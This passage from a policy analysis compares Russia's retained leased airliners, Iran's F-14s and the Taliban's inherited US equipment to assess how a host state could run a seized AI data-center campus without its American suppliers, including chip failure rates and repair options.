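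Most planes leased to Russian airlines were registered abroad, many in Bermuda. The country where a plane is registered certifies that it is fit to fly. In March 2022, Bermuda suspended the certificates of planes on its register that were in Russia because it could no longer oversee their safety, so they could not legally take off.

Russia got around this with a law passed the same month, which let airlines put the planes on the Russian register and fly them with Russian certificates. International rules allow a plane only one registration at a time, and the owners had not agreed to the change. Changing a plane's registration took little more than new paint on the fuselage. A Boeing 757 flown by the charter airline Azur Air went from the Bermudian registration VQ-BEY to RA-73072, according to a list of suspected export violations from BIS (2025).

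A separate government resolution let airlines keep the planes. It was due to expire at the end of 2024 but now runs to the end of 2026. In November 2026 the transport ministry proposed extending it to the end of 2028. As with temporary management, Russia never formally declared that the foreign owners had lost their property.

Russia was already under sanctions when it kept the leased planes, and returning them would not have ended the sanctions, so it gave up very little by keeping them. A supplier's threat to cut off a host state works only while the supplies are still flowing. If Washington stopped chip exports to the UAE over some other dispute, the UAE would lose one of its main reasons not to interfere with the chips already there.

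### How the airlines kept flying

Russian airlines lost authorized maintenance, easy access to original parts, and software updates. They began stripping stored planes for parts as early as July 2022, and the aviation regulator, Rosaviatsia, officially allowed this at the end of the year, according to Oliver Wyman's *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia's Commercial Aviation*. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that 25 to 30 percent of the fleet had probably been involved, though no precise data exist. Airlines could do this partly because air traffic fell by 13 percent in 2022, which left them with spare planes.

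In 2023 Russian airlines slowed their stripping of aircraft for parts because they were buying more parts through other countries. "As long as there's money, there's supply," an analyst told Novaya Gazeta Europe. The parts come through the Gulf states, Turkey and Azerbaijan, according to CargoForwarder Global's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026). Russian airlines also use substitute parts from independent manufacturers, who make them because airlines everywhere want cheaper alternatives to the originals.

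Aircraft stripping has nevertheless continued. In 2025 the state-controlled airline Aeroflot was due to receive eight Boeings solely to take them apart, in a deal worth about $130 million and funded by Russia's National Welfare Fund, according to the Ukrainian outlet Espreso (2025).

Repair shops in Russia and friendly countries were less successful. Aeroflot sent an Airbus to Iran for maintenance in 2023, and five months later the work was still unfinished. Iranian mechanics had spent their careers working on much older planes, and the electronics in newer ones need regular updates. Many Russian pilots and technicians have also left for jobs abroad.

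Russian airlines have also looked for whole planes. They brought Soviet-designed Tupolevs back from storage, and the Aeroflot subsidiary Rossiya planned to do the same with Boeing 747s. In October 2026 Russia asked Vietnam to lease it planes with crews and maintenance, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). The planes would be Airbuses or Boeings, so Vietnamese airlines could face sanctions.

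### Groundings and accidents

No single data series covers the whole period. The incident counts below are from Novaya Gazeta Europe, and the accident figures for Russia are from the Interstate Aviation Committee, a regional body that investigates crashes.

| Year | Fleet | Incidents | Accidents and deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,287 passenger planes in April (Novaya Gazeta Europe) | 61 | – |
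| 2023 | – | More than 180 | 21 accidents, 20 deaths |
| 2024 | – | 208 by the end of November | 40 accidents, 64 deaths |
| 2025 | 1,135 airliners in October, 1,088 of them airworthy (Rosaviatsia) | More than 800 by late November | 27 accidents, 73 deaths |
| 2026 | 130 of 673 grounded at the 11 largest airlines in summer (Kommersant) | – | 18 accidents, 16 deaths in the first half |

If the two fleet totals cover the same types of plane, the fleet shrank by about 12 percent in three and a half years. Rosaviatsia's figure of 1,088 airworthy planes looks much better than Kommersant's count of groundings less than a year later. This may be partly because a plane can have a valid certificate while it waits in a hangar for an engine.

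Kommersant, a business daily, found that 19 percent of planes at Russia's largest airlines were out of service in summer 2026, about double the normal rate. The Aeroflot group had grounded 37 of its 349 planes, while the other large airlines had grounded 93 of their 322, according to Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026).

The Moscow Times reported in *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) that airlines with many newer Western planes had the most trouble. S7, the largest private airline, had 33 of its 104 planes out of service, mostly because of engine problems. The Pratt & Whitney engines on its Airbus A320neos need periodic overhauls abroad. Those engines have also grounded planes in other countries, so sanctions are not the only cause. All 42 Boeing 737s at Pobeda, Aeroflot's low-cost airline, were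 flying. Some older planes were also grounded. Azur Air, which flies old Boeing 757s and 767s, had only six of its 23 planes cleared to fly after the regulator found serious engine problems.

The incident counts rise steeply, but the jump in 2025 is partly misleading because the 2024 and 2025 counts cover different events. The 2024 count included only incidents after takeoff, according to UATV's *Russian airlines report record number of accidents in 2024*. The 2025 count, in The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025), covered equipment malfunctions that led to emergency landings or canceled flights, and many of the canceled flights presumably never took off.

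Deaths have not followed the same trend. The Interstate Aviation Committee's figures include small planes and helicopters, and one crash accounted for 48 of the 73 deaths in 2025. The plane in that crash was a Soviet-made Antonov built in 1976, and investigators thought crew error was the most likely cause. Benson (2025), in *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems?*, used figures from JACDEC, a German air safety company, to show that Russia had lost about as many aircraft in crashes as in earlier years. JACDEC's chief executive said shortages of certified parts had probably caused more technical incidents, "but not to an extent where aircraft actually crash".

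Missing parts have so far had little visible effect on passengers. Russian airlines carried 50.8 million people in the first half of 2025, only 0.8 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to AK&M's *Passenger traffic of Russian airlines decreased by 0.8% in the first half* (2026). AEX.RU's *Росстат* (2026) reported a larger drop in June 2026, of 7.6 percent from a year earlier. Ukrainian drone attacks were also closing airports and disrupting fuel supplies in 2026, so missing parts cannot explain the whole drop.

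The fleet has shrunk far less than some forecast. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign intelligence service said it might shrink by more than half by 2026, but even if every plane grounded at the largest airlines in summer 2026 never flew again, those airlines would lose about a fifth of their fleet. The decline may still speed up. The head of Rosaviatsia has warned that Russia could lose 339 aircraft within five years in the worst case, 109 of them foreign-made, and analysts expect more retirements from 2027 as certified parts reach the end of their service lives.

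### Paying the owners

Between 2022 and 2025, Russian airlines settled foreign owners' claims on 204 of the 407 planes, according to Vedomosti. The government paid much of the cost of buying planes. Leasing companies had good reason to settle, because a plane without a trusted maintenance record is hard to lease to anyone else. Many of the companies also sued their insurers.

Russia also had a reason to pay, because an airline that owns its plane outright can fly it abroad with less fear that a former owner will have it seized. A government holding a cluster of AI chips would not have this worry, since the chips would never need to leave the country.

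### Why an AI cluster may not last as long

Unlike the Abadan refinery in 1951, Russia's airlines kept most of their customers, because those customers were in Russia. Airliners are also unusually well suited to seizure because they last for decades, and a 20-year-old Boeing carries as many passengers as it did when new. Iran's passenger planes were 28 years old on average in 2023, and about half of the fleet was still in use in 2021 despite many years of sanctions. Cloud companies, by contrast, write off their servers over about five or six years.

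Airliners also have a large second-hand market. Thousands of similar planes fly around the world, and dealers and independent workshops handle their parts, so a Russian buyer can conceal a purchase by using a middleman in Turkey. Smugglers get AI chips to banned buyers, but no comparable industry of independent firms makes approved substitutes for the specialized boards and networking equipment that connect the chips.

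Stripping some machines for parts to repair others would work better in a data center than at an airline. A cluster contains thousands of identical chips, and technicians could reuse working components from broken machines without endangering anyone. If a tenth of the chips failed, the rest could still run many jobs. The greater danger is a fault in something all the machines share, such as the cooling system or the software that manages the cluster, which could stop every chip at once. Russia has not faced this problem with its planes, because a breakdown in one does not ground the others.

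## American weapons inherited by hostile governments in Iran and Afghanistan

Russia's government chose to keep its leased airliners, but a hostile government can also inherit foreign technology when it replaces a friendly one. This happened with American weapons in Iran in 1979 and Afghanistan in 2021. In both countries, Americans had helped maintain the most complex equipment, and they left shortly before or after the government fell.

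### How revolutionary Iran got F-14s

The F-14 Tomcat was a US Navy fighter built around a powerful radar and a long-range missile, the Phoenix. The shah of Iran, then a close American ally, persuaded President Nixon to sell it to him. Iran received 79 F-14s with ten years of spare parts, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), an NPR story. No other foreign country flew the F-14. By late 1978 Iran had also received 284 Phoenix missiles, ten of them for training, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats*, which draws on interviews with Iranian pilots.

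The shah fled in January 1979, and at first the new government did not want his expensive fighters. In March it offered to sell all of them back along with their missiles, according to Trench Art's *The Saudi F-14*. American officials refused to pay what the shah had paid and suggested that US inspectors work out a reasonable price. The two sides still had no deal in November, when students took over the US embassy in Tehran. Washington then froze Iranian assets and cut off spare parts. By disputing the price, American officials may have lost their best chance to get the planes back.

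### What the departing Americans did

In the best-supported story of sabotage, an Iranian pilot told Smithsonian magazine that technicians from Hughes, which made the Phoenix missile, damaged 16 of the missiles at the main F-14 base before leaving. That would be about 6 percent of the Phoenix missiles not meant for training. The others sat in sealed cases in guarded underground bunkers. The pilot said Iran later repaired all 16 with parts stolen from the US Navy. The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* gives the same number but adds that the technicians may only have tried to damage them.

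Other stories are only rumors. *A Brief Overview of the F-14A Tomcat in Iranian Service* mentions a rumor that Americans sabotaged the planes themselves. Ruzicka, a former F-14 radar officer, repeats another, that the Americans left the spare parts in their bins but destroyed the filing system, so mechanics had to search several warehouses for each part. If that happened, it was a clever choice, since destroying an index takes much less time than destroying the parts.

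The loss of pilots and technicians did more damage to Iran's F-14 fleet than any confirmed sabotage. Twenty-seven F-14 pilots left Iran in 1979, including all but two of the first group to train on the plane. Many technicians left with the Americans, and the new government jailed some of those who stayed. The CIA's *Iran: Decline in Air Force Capability* (1980) said that fewer than 100 Iranians had trained as F-14 pilots before the revolution and that only three had finished the combat course. It predicted that few, if any, of the planes would be airworthy after the end of 1980.

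### Forty-six years without the supplier

After Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iran released jailed pilots and made them fly and teach. About a dozen F-14s were soon patrolling the border. The CIA's forecast was badly wrong, perhaps because its analysts had assumed that Iran would keep neglecting the planes, but the war gave Iran a strong reason to repair them.

Sources disagree on how many F-14s could fly during the war. Two 1984 CIA reports, *Iran's Air Force* and *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft*, give much lower numbers than Iranian accounts.

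| Date | F-14s able to fly | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | About 30 of 76 | CIA estimate |
| End of 1983 | 14 to 20 | CIA count from satellite images |
| July 1984 | 10 to 15 of 70 | CIA estimate |
| 1984 | 40 | Smithsonian magazine |
| 1986 | 25 | Smithsonian magazine |
| During the war | 20 to 30 | Analyst Farzin Nadimi, in Michigan Public |

The satellite count may be too low. The analysts believed that Iran had more fighters inside shelters but assumed these could not fly, because they saw no activity around them. The Iranian figures may be too high, since pilots and officials had reasons to exaggerate.

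The planes' combat record is even less certain. According to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*, Iran claims its F-14s destroyed at least 160 Iraqi aircraft, of which 55 are confirmed. The total is impossible to establish, according to Smithsonian magazine, because the air force's records had been repeatedly tampered with. The CIA thought Iran's air force as a whole had never been a significant factor in the war. Iranian pilots say one or two F-14s could make an Iraqi formation turn back, which would have been useful even if they shot nothing down.

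Iran kept some planes flying with parts stripped from others, but by 1984 it had nearly used up that supply. It could buy parts for its military Boeing 707s and 747s by re-registering the planes as civilian. According to the CIA, F-14 parts were almost impossible to buy because only the United States had them. Thieves and smugglers supplied some. In 1985 US authorities arrested eight suspects in an investigation of F-14 parts stolen from an aircraft carrier, and more arrests followed over the next decades.

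Small supplies mattered as much as large components. The Phoenix missile needed a scarce coolant to work, and Iran stopped using it in 1986 because it had run out of thermal batteries. Smithsonian magazine blames the shrinking number of usable planes on a lack of qualified mechanics rather than parts. The CIA found shortages of both. About 120 foreign technicians, many of them Filipino or Korean, were doing or supervising the air force's difficult maintenance.

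When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon used a shearing machine to tear them apart so that no parts could reach Iran, instead of storing them in the Arizona desert as usual. This could work because the United States owned every F-14 outside Iran. It could not do the same with AI chips, because companies in many countries own them.

Even so, Iran had about 24 of the planes in service in 2019, according to a survey cited in The Aviationist's *Israeli Air Force Strikes Iranian F-14 Tomcat Fleet at Isfahan Air Base* (2026). Tom Cooper, a historian of the fleet, believes only about ten could fly when war broke out in early 2026.

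Israel struck at least five F-14s in June 2025, according to TWZ's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* (2026), but at least two of those had been sitting idle. In March 2026 it attacked the F-14 base at Isfahan. In a satellite image from March 9, TWZ saw two destroyed F-14s and probably a third, while The Space Review counted at least eight. Cooper says some of the targets were wooden decoys. It is unclear whether any flyable F-14 survived. If none did, the strikes ended a fleet that 46 years of embargo had shrunk but not eliminated.

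### How the Afghan air force lost its mechanics

The United States spent nearly $90 billion on Afghanistan's security forces over two decades. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), is the main account of what happened to their equipment.

The Afghan air force was the government's greatest advantage over the Taliban, but it depended on foreign contractors. In December 2020 the Pentagon reported that Afghans did at most 40 percent of the maintenance on most types of aircraft. They could do most of the work on their old Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters. The United States was replacing those with more complex Black Hawks, which delayed the air force's self-sufficiency until at least 2030.

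Gannon's *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout* reports that SIGAR warned, months before President Biden announced the full withdrawal, that the Afghan air force would collapse without American maintenance and training. The United States began withdrawing the maintenance contractors in May 2021. In June, five of the air force's seven aircraft types became less ready to fly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog*. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, told SIGAR that 60 percent of the Black Hawks were out of service within months. After the contractors left, they could help only by video or phone. Soldiers at isolated bases ran out of ammunition because aircraft could not reach them.

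Some of the parts and supplies they needed were probably in Afghan warehouses. Contractors owned the computer system that tracked the inventory, and they gave Afghans very little access because American officials feared corruption. After the contractors left, Afghan officers had almost no way to see what they had or where it was. The rumored destruction of the parts index in Iran would have had the same effect, but in Afghanistan the effect was unintended and harmed an ally.

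A host state's dependence on American technicians is a flawed safeguard, because withdrawing support can harm a friendly government before a hostile one takes over. In Afghanistan, the withdrawal grounded the government's aircraft when it most needed them and helped the Taliban win. Cutting support to an allied government's AI data centers while it was fighting off a coup could weaken it in the same way.

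### What the Taliban got

The Pentagon estimated that $7.12 billion of equipment it had given to Afghan forces was still in the country when American troops left in August 2021. The equipment included about 43,000 vehicles worth $4.13 billion, 316,000 weapons worth $512 million and at least 78 aircraft worth $923 million. The Pentagon had "low confidence" in the data, partly because the inventory system's server had crashed earlier that year. It also did not know how much of the equipment worked.

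American troops disabled 78 aircraft at Kabul airport before leaving. Afghan pilots flew another 64 to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, out of the Taliban's reach, and the Taliban have asked for them back.

Claims conflict about how well the disabling worked. One senior Taliban leader said the group had repaired half of the aircraft disabled at the airport, while another official suggested it had restored only six Black Hawks. Even six would mean some of the damage was repairable. The Taliban have flown Mi-17s over a military parade, and one monitoring group recorded unconfirmed Taliban airstrikes on resistance fighters. SIGAR expected the Taliban to have trouble getting parts and fuel.

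Simpler equipment has been much more useful to the Taliban. Their soldiers carry American rifles and patrol in vehicles that the United States probably bought. According to Fox News, SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) described American-funded equipment, weapons and facilities as the core of the Taliban's security apparatus.

The Taliban air force's commander and former Afghan air force members said in interviews that about 4,300 people, including 33 pilots, had joined the new force. That would be roughly half of the old force. US military intelligence reported that these pilots needed jobs, considered the Taliban the country's most reliable employer and said nobody had threatened them.

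### Why Iran did better

Iran had a large stock of parts, and its technicians had trained with the American manufacturers. They could keep some very complicated planes flying once the war made it a priority. Afghan forces could not track their stocks of parts, and their mechanics had done less than half of the maintenance on most of their aircraft. The mechanics had learned to maintain the Mi-17s, which were among the aircraft that the Taliban later flew.

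The Americans had little time in either country when destroying everything clearly made sense. Washington was still discussing a purchase of the F-14s two months after the shah fled. In Afghanistan, destroying the equipment early would have disarmed an ally that was still fighting. The Afghan government collapsed on August 15, 2021, and the evacuation ended on August 30. During those roughly two weeks, American troops controlled only the airport.

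Evidence that rivals obtained American technology is thin in both cases. In 1985 Jane's Defence Weekly reported that Iran had let the Soviet Union test F-14s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Get U.S. Fighters*, but the claim remains unproven. In Afghanistan, experts worried about optical and communications equipment and about devices that jam roadside bombs. A former US Army specialist said the abandoned hardware would let a rival practice cyberattacks on systems it had previously found hard to reach. These warnings are plausible, but they do not establish that any rival got the equipment.

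### If the government changed around an AI campus

Suppose a hostile group took power in a host state and an American operator had a few hours before soldiers reached its AI campus. The operator could erase the model weights in that time, or destroy the keys needed to decrypt them. A developer with copies elsewhere would lose little, so the operator could do this even if the danger might pass.

Wrecking the chips would be slower and much harder to justify. If 50 people each smashed one chip a minute, a cluster of 35,000 would take them nearly 12 hours. They would also have to break the same part in every machine, or technicians could strip some machines to repair others. And if the coup failed that evening, the operator would have destroyed billions of dollars of equipment on a friendly government's territory. Most managers would probably wait for instructions, which might come too late.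 A built-in way to disable chips from abroad would remove the need to smash them by hand, but someone would still have to decide to use it.

At least some local engineers would probably stay. The new governments in Iran and Afghanistan both found skilled people willing to work for them, including some they had reason to distrust. The CIA reported that Iran kept some technicians against their will because it could not replace them. In the UAE, many skilled workers are foreign citizens and could leave if the government let them. Those who stayed might be unable to access the American company's systems without its passwords, just as Afghan officers had almost no access to their own inventory.

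Engineers who stay are not always loyal. Iranian ground crews sabotaged their own air force's planes and forced several F-14s into emergency landings. The CIA attributed much of the sabotage to the crews' jealousy of the pilots. A resentful data center administrator could similarly corrupt a training run without anyone noticing for weeks.

The new government might also use former employees to access data. SIGAR received reports that the Taliban had tried to summon former officials to open servers holding biometric records, such as fingerprints and iris images. SIGAR could not establish whether anyone had wiped them. These servers are a closer precedent for an AI data center than the F-14s, because their value was in the stored data and a few people knew how to reach it.

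China would probably want to use the chips more than take one apart, since smugglers can already supply samples. The new government could rent the cluster to Chinese companies over the internet, without shipping anything. China would also be interested in the American operator's security and management software. If the operator used the same software at its data centers in the United States, Chinese hackers could look for weaknesses in the captured copy and use them to attack those sites.

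## Running a seized AI cluster without its suppliers

A government that seized an AI campus would have to get the machines working before it could use them or rent them out. Suppose a host state takes over a finished 1-gigawatt campus, the planned size of Stargate UAE. Nobody damages the equipment or disables it from abroad, but the American companies withdraw their staff and permanently stop supplying software, parts and advice.

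The 2025 export approvals that Just Security describes worked out to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per 100 megawatts, or about 350,000 for this campus. The campus might hold more. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data center with 83,000 similar chips, or about 550,000 per gigawatt. Meta fits in more partly by running each chip below its maximum power. With 350,000 chips and 72 chips to a rack, the campus would have about 4,900 racks.

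Much depends on who ran the site before. A US cloud company normally uses its own proprietary control system, while a host-state company such as Core42 could run standard Nvidia software with its own staff. These are rough judgments of what each loss would do:

| What the site loses | US cloud company's system | Host-state staff on standard Nvidia software |
|---|---|---|
| Login and control systems abroad | Stops it within hours or days | Little effect if the systems are on site |
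| The operator's scheduling and storage software | Stops it until engineers build a replacement | Little effect |
| American engineers | Stops large jobs, slows the rest | Slows it |
| Replacement chips | Slows it over several years | The same |
| Switches and optical links | Slows it | The same |
| Pumps and power equipment | Stops part of the site | The same |
| Driver, firmware and security updates | Raises risk | The same |

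### The first hours

The American operator would cancel local passwords and cut the campus off from its network. At a cloud company's site, this would probably stop new work almost at once, because the software that manages logins, assigns jobs to machines and tracks where data is stored may depend on systems in other countries.

To build its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, Amazon had to work out what a cloud site needs to run on its own. One aim in AWS's *Design goals* is for the site to run indefinitely even if a military or geopolitical crisis isolates it. Amazon's ordinary cloud regions are largely independent of one another but share a few systems, including billing and account management, according to AWS's *Design approach*. The European site has its own versions of these, as well as its own login system, internet address directory, security center and authority for issuing certificates,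 the digital credentials that let machines recognize one another. The Stack reported that local staff have a copy of the source code they need to maintain the service.

An ordinary site would lack some of this, but it might not stop working immediately. Jobs already running could continue until a credential expired. Even without a seizure, Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, had a job crash when its login credentials expired mid-run, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

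Other software can run longer without contacting its supplier. Azure Local, Microsoft's system for customers' own premises, used to need a connection to Microsoft every 90 days to keep its support and functions (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). In February 2026, Microsoft began offering a fully disconnected version, but customers need specific permission to use it (Microsoft, 2026). Delos Cloud, a German company, has an agreement with Microsoft to keep services running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe (Delos Cloud, 2025).

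European governments want arrangements that give the people on site at a data center the software, source code and passwords, partly because they fear that Washington could order American companies to cut Europe off. The same arrangements in Abu Dhabi would make a seizure easier.

If Core42 had run a site with standard software, losing its suppliers might cause little disruption on the first day. The site's engineers would still have their passwords, and the scheduler would still be on a local server. The engineers would lose whatever the American tenants had encrypted or erased. If foreign networks also dropped their connections to the campus, customers abroad could no longer reach it, but the machines would keep working for users inside the country.

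### The first weeks

At the cloud company's site, local engineers would probably have to replace the proprietary system. This might be impossible on some custom servers because the firmware accepts only software with the company's digital signature, so those machines could stay unusable however skilled the engineers were.

Standard Nvidia servers would be much easier to run. Free software can handle most of the work of assigning jobs to machines, storing data and connecting the network. Reflection AI used Kubernetes, a free system for managing large groups of servers, and several free tools can detect faulty ones. A competent team could probably get a few hundred chips working within weeks.

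Getting hundreds of thousands of chips to work together is harder. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster that used 504 Nvidia chips to train a Korean language model. Tests on two to four servers went well, but with 60 servers the storage system became a bottleneck. Engineers from five organizations, including Nvidia and the storage supplier, shared their monitoring data to find the cause. Lablup believes no single team could have found it alone. In the same project, competition for access to data once made a job take more than eight hours to start. The seized campus would have about 700 times as many chips and no help from Nvidia or the storage supplier.

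The UAE has some of the people it would need. Core42 already runs chips in the United States and Africa as well as at home, according to Patel and colleagues. But only around 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated there, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia and over 90 percent in Israel, according to an estimate that Just Security cites. G42 is also short of talent compared with the big American cloud companies, according to Just Security. A seizure would give foreign engineers a strong reason to leave when the government needed them most.

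### Power, cooling and water

Electricity would be the host state's strongest advantage, because the state controls the grid and could give the campus priority. American companies could do little to stop this except refuse to repair equipment. Based on Zanon's figure for the full campus, 1 gigawatt would be about a twentieth of the UAE's current demand.

Several power failures at Reflection AI each made its entire fleet of chips unusable. Smaller faults do less harm because data centers divide their power supply into many parts. Meta's 150-megawatt site has 60 main switchboards, so losing one would idle about 1,400 chips. Losing a large substation transformer would be much worse, because it could shut down a big part of the campus and a replacement can take a long time to build.

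Each of the newest AI chips can draw 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and needs liquid cooling. If the pumps serving a hall and their backups failed, its chips would soon have to shut down. Such failures are rare at a well-maintained site. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that cooling caused only two of 678 interruptions in a Meta training job with about 32,000 chips. Many manufacturers, including Chinese ones, make pumps, valves and switchboards, so the host could probably replace most of them eventually.

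Evaporative cooling uses up water constantly, while a sealed loop needs only occasional topping up. Meta cools its racks with liquid but without a central supply of chilled water, so extra equipment beside each rack passes the heat to the air. Even at Meta's sites, the cooling system sometimes draws more power in summer than Meta planned for. Abu Dhabi is much hotter, so a campus with failing cooling equipment might have to switch off some racks every summer. The host state would control both the water and the electricity, and shortages of either would come mainly from war damage or its own mistakes.

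### How many chips would survive three years

Chips would be harder to replace than pumps. The best-known data on chip failures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78 percent of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* attributes 148 of the interruptions to failures of the chips or the links between them and 72 to failures of the chips' memory. Those 220 failures are equal to 1.3 percent of the number of chips, or about 9 percent a year at that rate.

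If a cluster starts with N0 chips and loses a fraction r of them every year without replacing any, the number left after t years is:

N(t) = N0(1 − r)^t

With r at 0.09, the campus would have about 264,000 chips after three years (350,000 × 0.91³), or three quarters of what it started with.

In Meta's later data, a job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 if both used eight chips per server. Counting only faults in the chips and their memory, the failure rate was about 3.3 percent a year. Adding faults in PCIe devices, a category that includes some chips and some storage drives, raises it to 5.2 percent. At those rates, 85 to 90 percent of the chips would survive three years.

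Even these rates probably overstate permanent losses, because interruptions often occur without a chip failing permanently. In 55 days, error codes from Lablup's 504 chips identified ten faults, an annualized rate of 13 percent. The listed remedy for each type of fault was to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the server.

Other evidence suggests that a seized cluster would be harder to run without its suppliers. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If every failure removed a machine for good, only 16 to 48 percent of the machines would be left after three years. That is far too pessimistic, since most parts of a broken machine still work, but it suggests how much ordinary operation relies on vendors. Newer hardware is not always more reliable. Memory errors were 3.2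 times as frequent on the H100 as on the older A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Reflection AI's main training run in 2026 had nearly three times as many interruptions per chip as Meta's 32,000-chip job, although some of them were software problems.

The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, but a new cluster has many early failures. A company training a small model cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by dealing with recurring faults, and found that machines that had failed once were likely to fail again, according to *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). Lablup saw the same pattern, with three of 63 servers accounting for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. A host state that seized a campus after its first year would therefore inherit more reliable chips than one that seized it in the first month.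 Wear would later push the failure rate back up.

Permanent chip failures will probably run below nine percent a year at first, but nine percent is a sensible figure for planning. Four percent is a reasonable optimistic case.

### Repair shops, spare parts and gentler use

China already has a repair industry for Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow it to buy. About a dozen small companies repair them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story. One fixes up to 500 chips a month, for $1,400 to $2,800 each, and tests them in a room that can hold 256 servers. Industry sources said a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. The repair shops have plenty of customers, even though Nvidia called using restricted products without its approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically",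 a claim it has an interest in making.

If 9 percent of its chips failed each year, the seized campus would have about 2,600 failed chips a month in its first year, enough work for five repair shops of that size. At 4 percent, it would need two or three. A friendly China could probably provide that repair capacity, and the repairs would cost very little compared with the cluster. These shops mainly fix older chips, though, and the newest racks are harder to work on.

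A rack of Nvidia's GB300 system has 18 trays, each with two boards, and each board carries two of the main AI chips, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). Nine more trays hold the switches that connect all 72 chips. If one failed chip puts k chips out of use, the formula becomes N(t) = N0(1 − r)^(kt). After three years, the share of chips still working would be:

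| What goes out of use when one chip fails | At 9% a year | At 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only that chip | 75% | 88% |
| Its board, with 2 chips | 57% | 78% |
| Its whole tray, with 4 chips | 32% | 61% |

In the worse case, a crew that threw out every tray with a fault would keep only a third of the cluster. If it moved good boards from broken trays into others, as Russian airlines do with parts from grounded planes, it would keep 57 percent. Actual losses would be smaller than those in the table, because faults tend to recur in the same machines and the second chip on a damaged board is often still usable.

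The racks also have spare capacity. Nvidia recommends using 64 of each rack's 72 chips for the main job and keeping eight in reserve, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*. An average rack losing 9 percent of its chips a year would use up that reserve in about 15 months. At 4 percent, the reserve would last almost three years. A rack can also work around a failed switch, and technicians can replace a tray while the rest of the rack keeps running.

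Diagnosing a fault in such a rack is harder. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that the copper connections at the back of the rack were still unreliable after long testing and that the tools for finding faults in them were poor. Semiconductor Engineering says repairs took about ten times as long as on the previous generation. The hardware has since matured enough for Reflection AI to run large jobs on it, but a local crew without Nvidia's help would probably leave some repairable racks switched off.

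The host could also make the chips last longer by running them at lower power, which would reduce wear from heat. Meta found that cutting each chip's power from 1,200 to 1,000 watts did not slow its memory, while cutting it to 800 watts slowed the memory by 15 percent. If running at lower power reduced the failure rate from 9 to 6 percent a year, 83 percent of the chips would survive three years. More drastically, the host could run half the campus and keep the other half for spares. If idle chips did not wear out, 175,000 spares could replace a 9 percent annual loss for 11 years, though the whole cluster would be badly out of date by then.

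### Network parts and missing updates

Optical links and switches would fail too, but rarely enough for the host to manage. The Chinese company Alibaba found that 0.057 percent of the links between its servers and switches failed each month, and 0.051 percent of those switches had critical errors or crashes, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. A campus with 350,000 such links would lose about 200 a month. If it replaced none, 98 percent would still work after three years. China is a major producer of optical modules, so the host could probably buy more. The specialized switches inside Nvidia's racks would be harder to find.

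Drivers keep working after a supplier stops updating them, but their bugs may never be fixed. At Meta, a firmware bug locked a growing number of storage drives into a read-only state. At Reflection AI, a bug in Nvidia's communication software caused a job to freeze instead of reporting an error when a network card failed. Nvidia fixed that bug in the next version. Without such fixes, local engineers would have to find workarounds, and they might not succeed with closed firmware.

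The cluster would also miss software updates that make training faster. Patel and Nishball measured a 57 percent gain in training speed on the same 128 H100s during 2024, entirely from better software. Gains on another model were slight between late 2024 and April 2025, by which time the chips had been in mass use for almost two years. A government would therefore lose the most from missing updates if it seized brand-new chips, which would also be the most valuable.

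Security would get worse as hackers found flaws that nobody on site could patch. The host could disconnect the campus from the internet, which would be sensible for military work but rule out renting the campus to foreign customers.

### Why training suffers more than answering queries

Training a large model usually requires all the chips in a job to work in step. When one fails, the whole job stops and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. A chip that slows down holds up all the others. Reflection AI's main training run, on 6,144 chips, restarted 103 times in about three weeks, or roughly once every five hours. The median restart took 9.7 minutes, but getting back to full speed took about an hour.

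Failures become more frequent as a job uses more chips. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would fail within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. Alibaba's links lasted far longer, but Meta's failure rate from all causes was just as high. With 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes and needed up to ten minutes to recover, which left only 44 percent of the time for training. At the same failure rate per chip, a job using all 350,000 chips on the seized campus would fail about every five minutes and never finish restarting.

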